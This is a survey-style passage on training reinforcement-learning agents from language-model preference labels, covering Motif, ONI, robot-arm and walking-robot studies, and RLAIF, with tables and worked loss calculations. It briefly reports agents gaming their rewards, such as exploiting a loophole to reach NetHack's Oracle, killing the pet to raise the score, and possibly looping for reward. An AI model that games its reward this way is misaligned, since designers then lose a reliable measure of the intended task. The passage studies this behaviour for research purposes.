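The prompt also tells the labeller to analyse the messages using only their text and its knowledge of NetHack. This instruction is meant to stop the model from inventing events, as it did with some other wordings. But it also rules out other evidence, and the labeller receives no record of what followed similar messages in the recorded games.

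Finally, the labeller has to answer "1", "2" or "none". A program searches the text for this answer and asks once more if it can't find one. If the second attempt fails, the program drops the pair. For most versions of the prompt, about 90% of queries produced a usable answer. When the two messages are identical, which happens in 5% to 10% of pairs, the program enters "none" without asking.

For the example pair, Llama 2 chose message A. Its explanation was that the staircase suggested a possible way deeper into the dungeon and that the helm could help in combat. Message B offered neither. Klissarov and colleagues rightly present this as an example of anticipation, but the prediction is wrong because "a staircase up" in NetHack leads to the level above. The label may still be right, since finding a staircase and an item is probably better than bumping into a wall. When the researchers paired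 message B with an empty message, Llama 2 output "none".

### Checking a label by swapping the order

Motif presents each pair to its labeller in only one order. A language model may be biased toward the first item, or answer differently when asked again. Tu and colleagues therefore query the model twice, reversing the order of the two trajectories the second time, and keep the label only if both answers pick the same trajectory.

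They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and they counted a label as correct if it agreed with the environment reward.

| Task | Correct without the check | Correct with the check | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63% | 72% | 37% |
| Open a door | 60% | 65% | 38% |
| Unlock a door | 66% | 72% | 34% |
| Pull a handle | 61% | 68% | 37% |

The labels that pass are more accurate, but many may still be guesses. Suppose the labeller knows the answer for 26% of the button pairs and tosses a coin each time for the other 74%. Without the check, accuracy would be 26% + 37% = 63%. The two tosses will disagree for half of the guessed pairs, so the check discards 37% of all pairs. The remaining 63% consists of the 26% the labeller knew and another 37% where its guesses happened to agree. Half of those guesses are correct, so accuracy with the check is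 (26 + 18.5) ÷ 63 ≈ 71%. These figures nearly match the first row of the table. Other mixtures of guesses and consistent errors could also produce them, but passing the check is clearly weak evidence that the labeller knew the answer.

Tu and colleagues compared discarding the contradictory pairs with recording them as ties, and found that discarding them made reward learning more efficient. Recording a tie treats the two trajectories as equally good, so training pulls their scores together, even though the contradiction may only mean that the labeller can't tell them apart. This happens often early in training, when both trajectories tend to be failures. In one pair, the arm drifted upwards in one trajectory and back to the left in the other, and neither came close to pressing the button.

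The check can't detect an error that the labeller makes consistently. Llama 2's mistake about the staircase concerns the content of the message, so it could easily remain when the order changes. The same is true of a preference for longer captions.

The same system has a second source of data, which is trajectories that the language model imagines. After choosing the better trajectory, the model writes an improved version that starts from the same position, and the program records the improved version as preferred. These imagined trajectories need not obey the laws of physics. In ablations on four tasks, removing them sharply lowered success rates. Both the observations and the preferences in this data come from the model's background knowledge, so part of the reward is learned from events that never happened in the environment.

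### Preferences and other kinds of label

A preference is only one of the things that a designer can request from a model.

| Output | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two observations | The model needs no numerical scale | Each query covers two items, and the answers need a fitted reward |
| "Helpful" or "unhelpful" for one observation | One item per query, and the answer can serve as the reward | A few coins and a rare treasure get the same reward |
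| Numerical score for one observation | The answer can serve as the reward | The scale has to stay consistent across queries |
| Program code that computes the reward | No further queries once the code exists | The code needs a readable description of the state |
| Similarity between the observation and a description of the goal | Fast and cheap | The measure may miss what the description means |

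*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these options: preferences, numerical scores, code and similarity. The tests covered simple web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, and the agents received no environment reward. Only preferences produced useful rewards in all four domains, and similarity did worst overall. Numerical scores did nearly as well as preferences on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but much worse on NetHack.

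Numerical scores are still attractive because they are simple. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label individual video game frames with rewards, so its method needs neither on-screen text nor a programmable environment.

The success of reward code depended on what information the code could use. These methods often show the model the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables, which Zheng and colleagues consider a limitation. Code that judges an image or a sentence is also hard to write. However, access to the source code helps with detecting substitution. The model can read in the code that a key opens only a door of the same colour, whereas one that compares captions has to assume how the lock works.

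Zheng and colleagues also demonstrated the weakness of similarity by giving agents two opposite goals: collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold. A reward based on the similarity of individual words produced almost identical behaviour for both, because their descriptions share most of their vocabulary. A reward based on a language model's verdicts produced clearly different behaviour.

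### Fitting the scores

Asking the labeller about every observation during training is the simplest approach, but it is usually too slow. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the agent collected about 30,000 observations per second. Over two billion steps, an 8-billion-parameter labeller could label only about 810,000 captions, or roughly one observation in 2,500. Motif instead trains a small network $r_\phi$, with adjustable numbers $\phi$, to imitate the labeller. Once trained, the network can score any message almost instantly.

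Let $w$ be the weight that a label gives to the first of two observations, $o_1$ and $o_2$. It is 1 for the answer "1", 0 for "2" and ½ for "none". Training looks for the $\phi$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + (1-w)\,\log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs, and $P_\phi$ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the network's scores. The loss is called the cross-entropy loss, and it is small when the network assigns a high probability to the labels the labeller gave.

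Suppose messages A and B both start with a score of 0. The predicted probability of the label "1" is 50%, and the pair contributes −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. If training raises A's score to 2 and leaves B's at 0, the probability rises to 88% and the contribution falls to 0.13. If training instead raised B's score to 2 and left A's at 0, the contribution would be 2.13.

For a tie, each direction gets half the weight. Message B and the empty message contribute 0.69 to the loss if their scores are equal, and 1.13 if the scores differ by 2, so training pulls the two scores together. If the program dropped ties instead, this pair would not keep the scores from drifting apart.

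The network takes only the message as input, character by character, so messages with similar spelling tend to get similar scores, and a rare message can get a sensible score without a label of its own. But a message gets the same score in every situation. For example, "The door opens." gets the same score when the hero is starving as when a new part of the dungeon lies ahead.

Cross-entropy can give heavy weight to wrong labels. If the network scores one item 4 higher than the other and the label ranks them in the opposite order, the pair adds about 4.0 to the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels. It measures the distance between the label and the predicted probability, so each pair adds at most 1. This limits the damage from occasional mistakes, but not from a consistent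 bias.

A fitted network can work better than asking the labeller directly. Chen and colleagues trained a network to compare pairs of images and tested it against querying the vision-language model at every step. The trained network produced better agents, and the researchers think this is because training smooths out noise in the individual answers.

### Turning scores into rewards

Motif doesn't pass the scores to the agent as they are. It first shifts and rescales them so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then it applies

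$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

where $m$ is the message, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, $\epsilon$ is the median score, $N(m)$ is how often this exact message has appeared in the current episode, and $\beta$ is 3.

Suppose message A has a rescaled score of 1.6, message B has −0.4, and the median is 0. The agent gets nothing for message B, which falls below the threshold. For message A it gets 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third time. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, the agent can never get more than 1.2 × 1.6 ≈ 1.9 from message A in one episode, however long it stays on the staircase. The count applies to the exact wording, so a message about three gold pieces and one about four have separate counts.

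The threshold is meant to remove noise, because the labeller's preferences about unremarkable messages are unreliable. It also removes information, because the messages with the lowest scores, such as those about kicking the hero's kitten, then earn zero instead of a penalty.

Klissarov and colleagues varied both settings and found that performance was stable over a wide range, except when they removed the count by setting $\beta$ to 0, which made agents fall into endless loops. The labeller favoured interacting with objects such as armour and weapons. That is sensible for an ordinary player, but the actions available in this version of the task didn't let the agent use those objects.

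The labeller preferred message A because it offered a way down and a useful helmet, the orcish helm, but neither reason applied to the agent in that task. The label came from general knowledge of NetHack. The count limited the harm from the label but did not correct it.

Many environments have no exact messages to count. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues therefore tried to get the same effect through the prompt. They showed the labeller two sequences of observations instead of two single observations and asked it to avoid sequences with repetitions. This worked about as well as the count, but only if they collected the labels during training and the learned reward could use past observations. A function that scores one observation at a time can't tell whether the same thing has happened before.

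The reward can also depend on how the image changes over time. Chen and colleagues compare the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The agent gets 1 if the trained comparison network picks the later image, −1 if it picks the earlier one, and 0 if the network's confidence is low or its choice changes when the order of the images is swapped. The system then averages this with an ordinary score for the current image.

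Their RingWorld task shows why scores for individual states aren't always enough. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. If each position had to score higher than the one before it, the starting position would have to score higher than itself after one lap. A network that scores pairs of states can rate the clockwise step higher at every position. However, its rewards need not cancel out around a loop, so they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. In RingWorld the designers want endless laps, but in another task the same property could let an agent collect reward by going in circles, as the cyclist did.

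Chen and colleagues also tested the safer option of subtracting the earlier image's score from the later one's. This produced worse agents than the trained comparison network did. When scores are unreliable, small differences between them are even less reliable.

### Training the agent

The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r$$

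where $r$ is the environment reward and the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance. Klissarov and colleagues used an $\alpha_1$ of 0.1, so message A adds 0.16 on its first appearance. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent learns from the labels alone, and such an agent reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. When the goal was to maximise the score, agents did best with an $\alpha_2$ of about 0.1 as well. Larger values gradually brought the result down to that of an agent without labels.

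Motif doesn't update the learned reward during this step. If the agent reaches situations that the recorded agents never saw, the network has to score unfamiliar messages by their resemblance to familiar ones. If the environment reward contradicts a label, the agent can learn to ignore the label, but the reward function stays the same.

### Labelling while the agent learns

Zheng and colleagues designed ONI to work without the recordings. The agent plays and learns on one machine and sends new captions to a language model on another. Neither machine waits for the other, so the agent runs at 80% to 95% of its normal speed. The language model can't label captions as fast as they arrive, so it always takes the most recent one first. Training for two billion steps takes about 20 hours.

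The researchers tried three ways of turning the answers into a reward. In each, they divided the reward by the cube of the message count, as in Motif.

| Variant | Question to the labeller | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Is this caption helpful? | Stored answer (1 or 0), and 0 if there is no answer yet |
| Classification | Is this caption helpful? | 1 if a trained network gives a probability above 50% that it is helpful, otherwise 0 |
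| Ranking | Which of two captions is better? | Score from a network fitted as in Motif |

Classification matched Motif on three of four NetHack tasks and came close on the fourth, which requires finding a character called the Oracle. Hashing did slightly but consistently worse than classification. Ranking did not significantly outperform classification, even though it can express finer differences. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks cover too little of the game for those differences to matter. Their result qualifies the case for preferences. Comparisons beat numerical scores in the study by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, but on NetHack yes-or-no labels did about as well as comparisons.

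Hashing needs many more labels than classification. When the researchers kept only 1% of the answers, hashing's performance collapsed, while classification did about as well as before because its network had learned to apply an answer about one message to similar messages. Giving the labeller four graphics processors instead of one produced many more answers but did not significantly change performance.

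The choice of captions to compare mattered more. Agents get the same few messages repeatedly, most often the blank one. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates, leaving about 70,000 different captions, the ranking variant failed to learn. They attribute this to the blank message now appearing in hardly any pairs, which left the network with a poor estimate of that message's score, even though the agent received that score constantly.

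Changing the labeller also had less effect than earlier results suggested. Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents. Zheng and colleagues saw no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1 on the two tasks they tested.

ONI's prompt contains more advice than Motif's. For hashing and classification, it names the game, asks the labeller to recall the goal, repeats the hint about the score and adds four worked examples. The researchers explain, for instance, that hearing someone count money is extremely helpful because it means gold is nearby, whereas a closed door is neutral. This is also background knowledge, but it comes from the designers.

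Labelling the agent's own experience changes which captions the labeller sees, but it still judges each caption without any information about what happened next. In the hashing and classification variants, each caption is also labelled only once. If the agent finds a thousand helmets and can't wear any of them, the helmet caption keeps its first label.

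## When AI-labelled preferences have produced capable agents

Agents trained on a language model's preferences have beaten conventionally trained agents at NetHack, opened a drawer with a real robot arm and climbed stairs as a simulated four-legged robot. The same approach has failed on other tasks that look no harder. The labellers range from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5-mini (2025), and the older ones were much weaker than the models of 2026. A failure from 2023 or 2024 may therefore reflect a weak labeller rather than a flaw in the method.

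### NetHack, with a labeller from 2023

In the Motif experiments by Klissarov and colleagues, agents trained only on Llama 2 70B's labels outscored agents trained on the game score, and agents that received both rewards did better still. These results are averages over ten runs.

The two rewards led to different styles of play. The score rewards reaching new dungeon levels and collecting gold, so agents trained on it rushed downstairs and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on the labels lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels. Killing the hero's pet also raises the score, because a living pet takes kills from the hero. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games and those trained on the labels in 33.4%, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

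Motif's reward for a message shrinks each time the message repeats, so the agents might have done well just by seeking variety. To test this, the researchers replaced every message's learned score with 1. They also tried three established methods that reward an agent for novel observations. None was competitive with Motif on the score task, so the labels contributed something beyond a reward for novelty.

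The advantage depended on how rare the environment reward was. In the three staircase tasks, an agent gets a reward only when it first reaches the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, depending on the task. On the easiest task, Motif learned faster, but random network distillation (RND), one of the novelty methods, ended with a higher success rate. On the other two, agents trained on the environment reward alone never succeeded, and adding RND didn't help. Motif made significant progress on both using only the reward learned from the labels, and more when the environment reward was added. An agent can find the first staircase by wandering about, so it has little need of the labels there, but they help much more when it has to survive three levels without any other feedback. On a harder task still, finding the Oracle, Motif reached a success rate of about 30%, largely by exploiting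 a loophole.

On the third-level task, agents succeeded more often as the labeller grew from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. The researchers had expected this, since a model that knows more about NetHack should judge its events more accurately. Larger models are also better at following instructions, which might explain some of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues later saw no significant difference between two sizes of Llama 3.1, so the effect may be specific to Llama 2.

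Llama 2 could also work out the goal for itself. With a prompt that named the game but gave no hint about monsters, gold or stairs, the labels alone still produced agents with a good score. Adding one sentence of hints raised the score significantly. Other sentences steered the agents towards particular kinds of play:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Measure | Change from the prompt without hints (95% interval) |
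|---|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | Gold collected | +106% (64% to 157%) |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | Dungeon level reached | +17% (9% to 26%) |
| Prefer agents that engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% (140% to 161%) |

The small effect on descents may have to do with the rest of that prompt, which told the labeller never to prefer agents that fight. Agents that don't fight gain little experience, and the deeper levels are more dangerous.

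All three rewards were learned from the same pairs of recorded messages, so they differed only because of the prompt and what Llama 2 associated with it. The gold prompt raised the rank of "In what direction?", a message the game displays when the hero interacts with a door. Klissarov and colleagues think this happened because Llama 2 associated the door with gold behind it. The combat prompt made the reward favour attacking the hero's own dog, which the default prompt had discouraged.

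### Four domains, with labellers from 2024

NetHack might have been an unusually good fit. It prints captions for its own events, and people have written about it for decades. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues therefore added three other domains:

- MiniWob, a set of small web pages, from which they took five hard tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes and playing tic-tac-toe
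- Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden word and the game colours each letter to show how close the guess was
- Meta-World, from which they took three robot-arm tasks that the labeller saw as images

Llama 3 labelled text, and PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, labelled images. Preferences were the only kind of label that worked in all four domains. Each result is an average of ten runs.

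The researchers also tested direct play by GPT-4o, a stronger model than either labeller, using worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism. It did about as well as the preference-trained agents on MiniWob but poorly in the other three domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini performed similarly to GPT-4o, and showing the model the learned reward while it played made no significant difference. These models are from 2024, and current ones are much better at acting.

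On a scale normalised to 100, agents trained on preferences averaged 89.9, while agents trained on rewards that people had designed for the same domains averaged 86.3. However, the first average includes Meta-World results obtained after the researchers fine-tuned the labeller on captioned images, because the original PaliGemma had done badly on one of the tasks. The average therefore overstates what the labellers achieved without extra training.

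The comparison with reward code on Meta-World shows how much information each method needed:

| Source of the reward | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma's preferences between images | none | 72% |
| GPT-4o's code, working from images | none | 0% |
| GPT-4o's code, working from images | expert demonstrations | 79% |
| GPT-4o's code, working from position readings | none | 5% |
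| GPT-4o's code, working from position readings | background on how the environment functions | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B's code, working from position readings | background on how the environment functions | 10% |

GPT-4o needed information about this particular environment before it could write useful code. PaliGemma, a much weaker model, matched it without that information when labelling preferences, because it only had to judge whether an image looked like a completed task.

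Training these agents also took little computation. With a million steps of experience, training on preferences reached 72% success. Fine-tuning a language model to imitate an expert and choose the actions itself reached 87%, but it took about 350 times as much computation and a large set of expert data. Training that model by reinforcement learning alone reached 9%.

The choice of labeller mattered mainly for images. Replacing Llama 3 with Qwen 2.5 made little difference in the text domains, but replacing PaliGemma with Llama 3.2-V significantly improved the Meta-World results.

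### Good labels from models that predict badly

In the same study, the researchers asked language models to write out the next observation, given what had happened so far. They excluded Meta-World because the models couldn't generate images. The predictions were correct 65% of the time on MiniWob, 28% on Wordle and 0% on NetHack. Yet rewards from language models had trained good agents in all three domains.

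The percentages overstate the models' ignorance. A MiniWob page is fully visible and always responds to a click in the same way, so a perfect player could score 100%. In Wordle, the next colours depend on the hidden word, which even a perfect player usually doesn't know. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game and its fights depend partly on chance, so even a human expert couldn't reliably write out the next screen. The study's two-choice test largely avoids this problem, and the models did relatively poorly on that too, so they did lack some knowledge of the dynamics, though it is hard to say how much.

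A labeller needs less than this. If one Wordle board leaves 3 possible words and another leaves 40, a labeller can see that the first is better without knowing the hidden word or the colours that the next guess will produce. In terms of the bootstrapped return, a label on two single observations depends only on which has the higher $\tilde V$. Many different sets of imagined dynamics $\tilde P$ give the same order, so a labeller could be wrong about almost every individual transition and still rank the states correctly.

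Evidence suggests that the ranking was correct. For Wordle, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues programmed a nearly optimal player, and the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with that player's value function. They had no such player for NetHack and Meta-World, so they compared the learned reward with the value function of the agent in training. The correlation rose as the agent improved, so the labels resembled the judgements of a competent player more than those of a beginner. In Door Key, an agent trained on the labels reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the environment reward.

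The agent then learned the transitions by acting. GPT-4o couldn't do this when it played directly, so it had to know already what each action would do, as well as which states were worth reaching. The researchers suggest this as one reason for its poor results, but add that it doesn't fully explain its performance on Wordle.

Knowing what progress looks like is different from knowing the environment's dynamics. A high correlation between the learned reward and the value function shows only that the labeller's idea of progress fits the environment, which can also happen with substitution.

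### Robot arms, with labellers from 2024 to 2025

More recent work on robot arms has mostly used images. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five sources of reward on six Meta-World tasks, such as closing a door and pushing a ball. The methods that needed a vision-language model as a labeller used InternVL3-78B, an open model from 2025. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

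| Source of the reward | Open a drawer | Press a button | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the image and the task description | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Code written by a model | 35% | 54% | 63% |
| Preferences calculated from the environment reward | 10% | 41% | 51% |
| The model's preferences between random pairs (RL-VLM-F) | 34% | 18% | 65% |
| SPEAR | 86% | 67% | 89% |

In the third row, the labels came from the simulator's own reward, so they were more reliable than any model's, but the agents still did worse on average than those trained on a vision-language model's labels. The methods also differ in how they choose pairs, so this isn't a clean comparison of labellers, but it does show that accurate labels alone don't ensure good performance.

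Similarity came last, as it had in the four-domain study. Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in their VLM-AR3L experiments. CLIP, a model often used to measure such similarity, was poor at picking the better of two images.

SPEAR added a small network that predicted which pairs the labeller could tell apart, and used its queries on those pairs. It also started each agent on a rough reward that the model had written as code, based on quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The agent switched to the reward learned from preferences only when the coded reward stopped improving, so the 89% is not a result for preferences alone. *CoRe* (2026) also combines two rewards for robot arms, a formal one for the structured features of a task and one learned from preferences between videos. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*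 (2025) instead trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward function. It surpassed earlier rewards from vision-language models on Meta-World and also worked on real tasks with recordings of imperfect behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also ran their whole procedure on a real robot, with the small Qwen3-VL-8B as labeller. The arm learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps of about a second each, using 720 comparisons. Opening a window took 660 comparisons and pushing a ball took 500. A person had to put the object back after every attempt. Wu and colleagues report when each policy converged but not how often it then succeeded.

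*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports the clearest negative results. Its labellers were small models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for a simulated kitchen. The researchers measured label accuracy on 100 images per task, where always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. They then tried both adding the learned reward directly to the environment reward and using it only as a potential.

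| Task | Correct labels | Learned reward added directly | Learned reward as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | helped | helped |
| Stove burner | 70% | interfered with learning | helped |
| Light switch | 60% | interfered with learning | helped |
| Press a button | 59% | interfered with learning | helped |
| Open a window | 55% | helped | helped |
| Open a door | 49% | worse than no added reward | helped slightly |
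| Open a drawer | 48% | worse than no added reward | helped slightly |

Label accuracy doesn't predict the third column well. Labels that were 70% correct did harm in the stove burner task, while labels that were 55% correct helped in the window task. A few wrong labels in a place where the agent can linger probably matter more than the overall error rate.

The reward never did lasting harm when used as a potential, as the theorem by Ng and colleagues predicts. On the button task, it outperformed a reward that people had designed for fast learning. To test how accurate the labels must be, the researchers replaced the labeller with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. On the door task, clear gains began at about 60% accuracy, but every version eventually outperformed the environment reward alone, including one in which all the labels were wrong. The researchers suspect that any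 added reward makes the agent explore more. If so, an improvement over an agent trained without labels is weak evidence that the labels were informative, and a study needs a control with scrambled or reversed labels to show that they were.

Ovis2 also had a strong order bias. It chose the second image in at least 80% of the Meta-World comparisons, whatever the images showed, and almost never declined to answer. Wu and colleagues had the labeller describe each image separately and encouraged it to abstain when unsure, which removed most of the order bias they had seen with a simpler prompt.

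### Walking robots and traffic lights, with labellers from 2025

Walking is hard to judge from a single picture, so in *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini numerical data from a simulated four-legged robot, sampled at even intervals along its path. They asked which of two trajectories followed the commanded speed better, which was more stable and which was smoother. A network learned a score for each criterion, and the robot's reward was the change in the weighted total from one step to the next.

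Robots trained only on these labels performed as well as robots trained on an expert-designed reward with ten terms on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, and did better on some terrains. Agents trained on reward code generated from the same prompts stopped improving at a lower level of performance.

Asking about each criterion separately was essential. An earlier method called LAPP asks for a single overall judgement and normally adds the result to an environment reward. Without that reward, it failed to produce useful walking. The researchers checked the labels on 100 pairs of trajectories:

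| Way of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 63% | | | |
| One overall judgement, with LAPP's prompt | 68% | | | |
| Three judgements from one prompt | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| A separate prompt for each, majority of several answers | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall figures use the full expert reward as the standard and the others use parts of it, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, changing only the way of asking improved the speed labels by 21 percentage points. All three criteria were necessary, since the best pair reached only about half the performance of the full set.

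Much of the knowledge in this reward came from the designers. They chose the criteria, stated in the prompt that the robot's body should stay near a given height, and gave smoothness more weight on stairs than on flat ground. GPT-5-mini mainly had to compare numbers, such as recorded speeds and tilts, so the terrain's physics directly affected the labels. If the floor became slippery, those numbers would change and so would the judgements, whereas a caption such as "you hold the key" would stay the same.

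The result in traffic control was more mixed. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) trained an agent to set the lights at one simulated crossroads. GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, read descriptions of five-second scenes that listed the queues, the number of vehicles that had passed and the carbon emitted, and chose the scene that better combined high throughput with low emissions.

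The resulting agent did better than agents trained on either objective alone, but slightly worse than one trained on a weighted sum of the two. Throughput was similar, but emissions were about 65 grams of carbon per second, compared with 60 for the weighted-sum agent. The researchers had tried nine weightings to find the best sum, a search the labeller was meant to avoid. GPT-4.1-nano labelled 44% of comparisons as uncertain or showing no difference, and the program discarded those pairs.

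As in NetHack, the prompt could steer the agent. When traffic was equal in both directions and the prompt asked for balance, throughput was almost equal. The north-south road's share of throughput rose to 58% when the prompt mentioned buses on that road, and to 77% when it mentioned possible emergency vehicles. The labeller responded to how strong the request was as well as which road it favoured.

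### Conditions that recur where the method works

Four conditions recur in the successful cases, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Researchers have tested visible progress most directly. Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps between pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations and averaged the results of five vision-language models. For frames 1 to 5 steps apart, the models abstained 76% of the time and were right in 61.5% of their remaining answers. Accuracy was 97% at 11 to 20 steps and 99.7% beyond 30 steps, where the models abstained 28% of the time. The results for the longest gaps cover only two of the four tasks. Accuracy may well be lower during training, because a demonstration moves steadily towards the goal, whereas an untrained agent produces many pairs in which neither image shows any progress.

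They then used a simulated labeller with the same pattern of errors and abstentions to test the effect on learning. On the drawer task, the success rate was 14% with random pairs, 70% with pairs chosen only for being easy to tell apart, and 81% with pairs chosen for being both easy to tell apart and informative. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from giving RL-VLM-F a loss function that tolerates wrong labels, which also suggests that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem than mistakes.

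Experiments also suggest that the labelled data should cover the kinds of state the agent will reach. Motif's performance collapsed only after large cuts to its data. Its agents sometimes doubled the score of the agents that had made the recordings, so the data need not include expert play. But labels collected in advance were not enough when Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues replaced the message count with an instruction in the prompt. Exploration matters for the same reason. With the simulated labeller, SPEAR's agents reached about 25% success without its exploration methods. Alternating with a random policy raised this to 74%, starting on the code reward raised it to 67%, and combining the two raised it to 88%.

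The claim that informative captions matter is mostly an inference. The walking robot's labeller received the commanded and actual speeds, and the traffic labeller received the emissions, so their inputs already contained most of what they had to judge. None of these studies removed such information while keeping the rest of the experiment the same. An easy test would be to remove the carbon figure from the traffic descriptions and check whether the labels still favour low emissions.

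Some evidence suggests that labels are better when the model is familiar with the domain. Larger Llama 2 models gave better results on NetHack, although they have other advantages besides knowing more about the game. The researchers who used Ovis2 suspect that it failed on Meta-World's bright green drawer and solid black door because both look so unusual, but they didn't test this. The best evidence comes from a variant of Wordle with an altered colour code, where the labels tracked value poorly until the prompt explained the new rules.

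Familiarity is also the condition that most limits what these successes can show. In almost all of these experiments, the labeller could have predicted how the environment behaves from its training text: NetHack's staircases lead to new levels, drawers open when the arm pulls them, and long queues at a junction are bad for traffic. The agents' success therefore cannot rule out substitution.

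## AI-labelled preferences for language models and the agents built on them

A labeller that compares two written answers usually has no environment dynamics to misjudge, but its background knowledge still matters because it can catch a false statement only if it knows the truth or can look it up. Success is also harder to interpret, because a chatbot that improves after training on the labeller's preferences may have learned the task by trying different answers or may have acquired knowledge that a stronger labeller already had.

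### Human labels and model labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI preference labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained copies of PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, on preferences from either humans or the much larger PaLM 2 L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

The labeller first wrote down its reasons. A program then read the probabilities that the labeller would continue with "1" or "2", which gave a label such as 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a single choice. The program asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The remaining steps were the same for both kinds of label. The researchers fitted a reward model, a network that computes a learned reward for text, and used it to train the policy. People then compared the outputs.

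| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a labeller of the policy's own size beat the starting model | 68% | not reported |
| Direct scoring beats the starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between AI and human labels in the first three rows are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately and found 88% harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and people may favour longer answers, but the trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

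The fourth row is the most informative about where the improvement came from. The small labeller agreed with human choices on 62.7% of the summary pairs and the large one on 78.0%, but the small labeller's labels produced almost the same improvement. The difference between 68% and 71% is not significant. Fitting a reward to many labels probably averaged out much of the small labeller's error.

For direct scoring, Lee, Phatale and colleagues dropped the reward model. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the program averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of a 7 and an 8 gave 7.5 before rescaling. In helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model. The policy could not have learned from a stronger labeller, so the starting model must already have been better at recognising a good answer than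 at writing one.

### Preferences or a better teacher

Most chatbots trained on AI feedback at the time did use a stronger model. They first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers written by a teacher. In popular datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote these answers and GPT-4 provided the preferences for the next stage. Any improvement in that stage could therefore be due to learning from preferences or to the switch to GPT-4.

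Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations by comparing training on GPT-4's preferences with training on its answers, using the same set of instructions. In the RLAIF version, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions and then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In the control, the model imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's answers beat those of an older model on 805 other instructions. This set-up favours RLAIF, since GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts.

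RLAIF clearly improved on imitating GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 did as well as RLAIF or better for every model trained, and the result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 also wrote the first 10% of the example answers, adding its preferences brought little or no improvement over imitation alone.

Llama 7B barely improved with GPT-4's preferences, even in the favourable case. The researchers suspected that its answers were too poor to learn from, so they swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's. The problem was mostly in Llama itself, since Mistral's data raised Llama's win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%, and Llama's data lowered Mistral's only from 71.1% to 68.5%.

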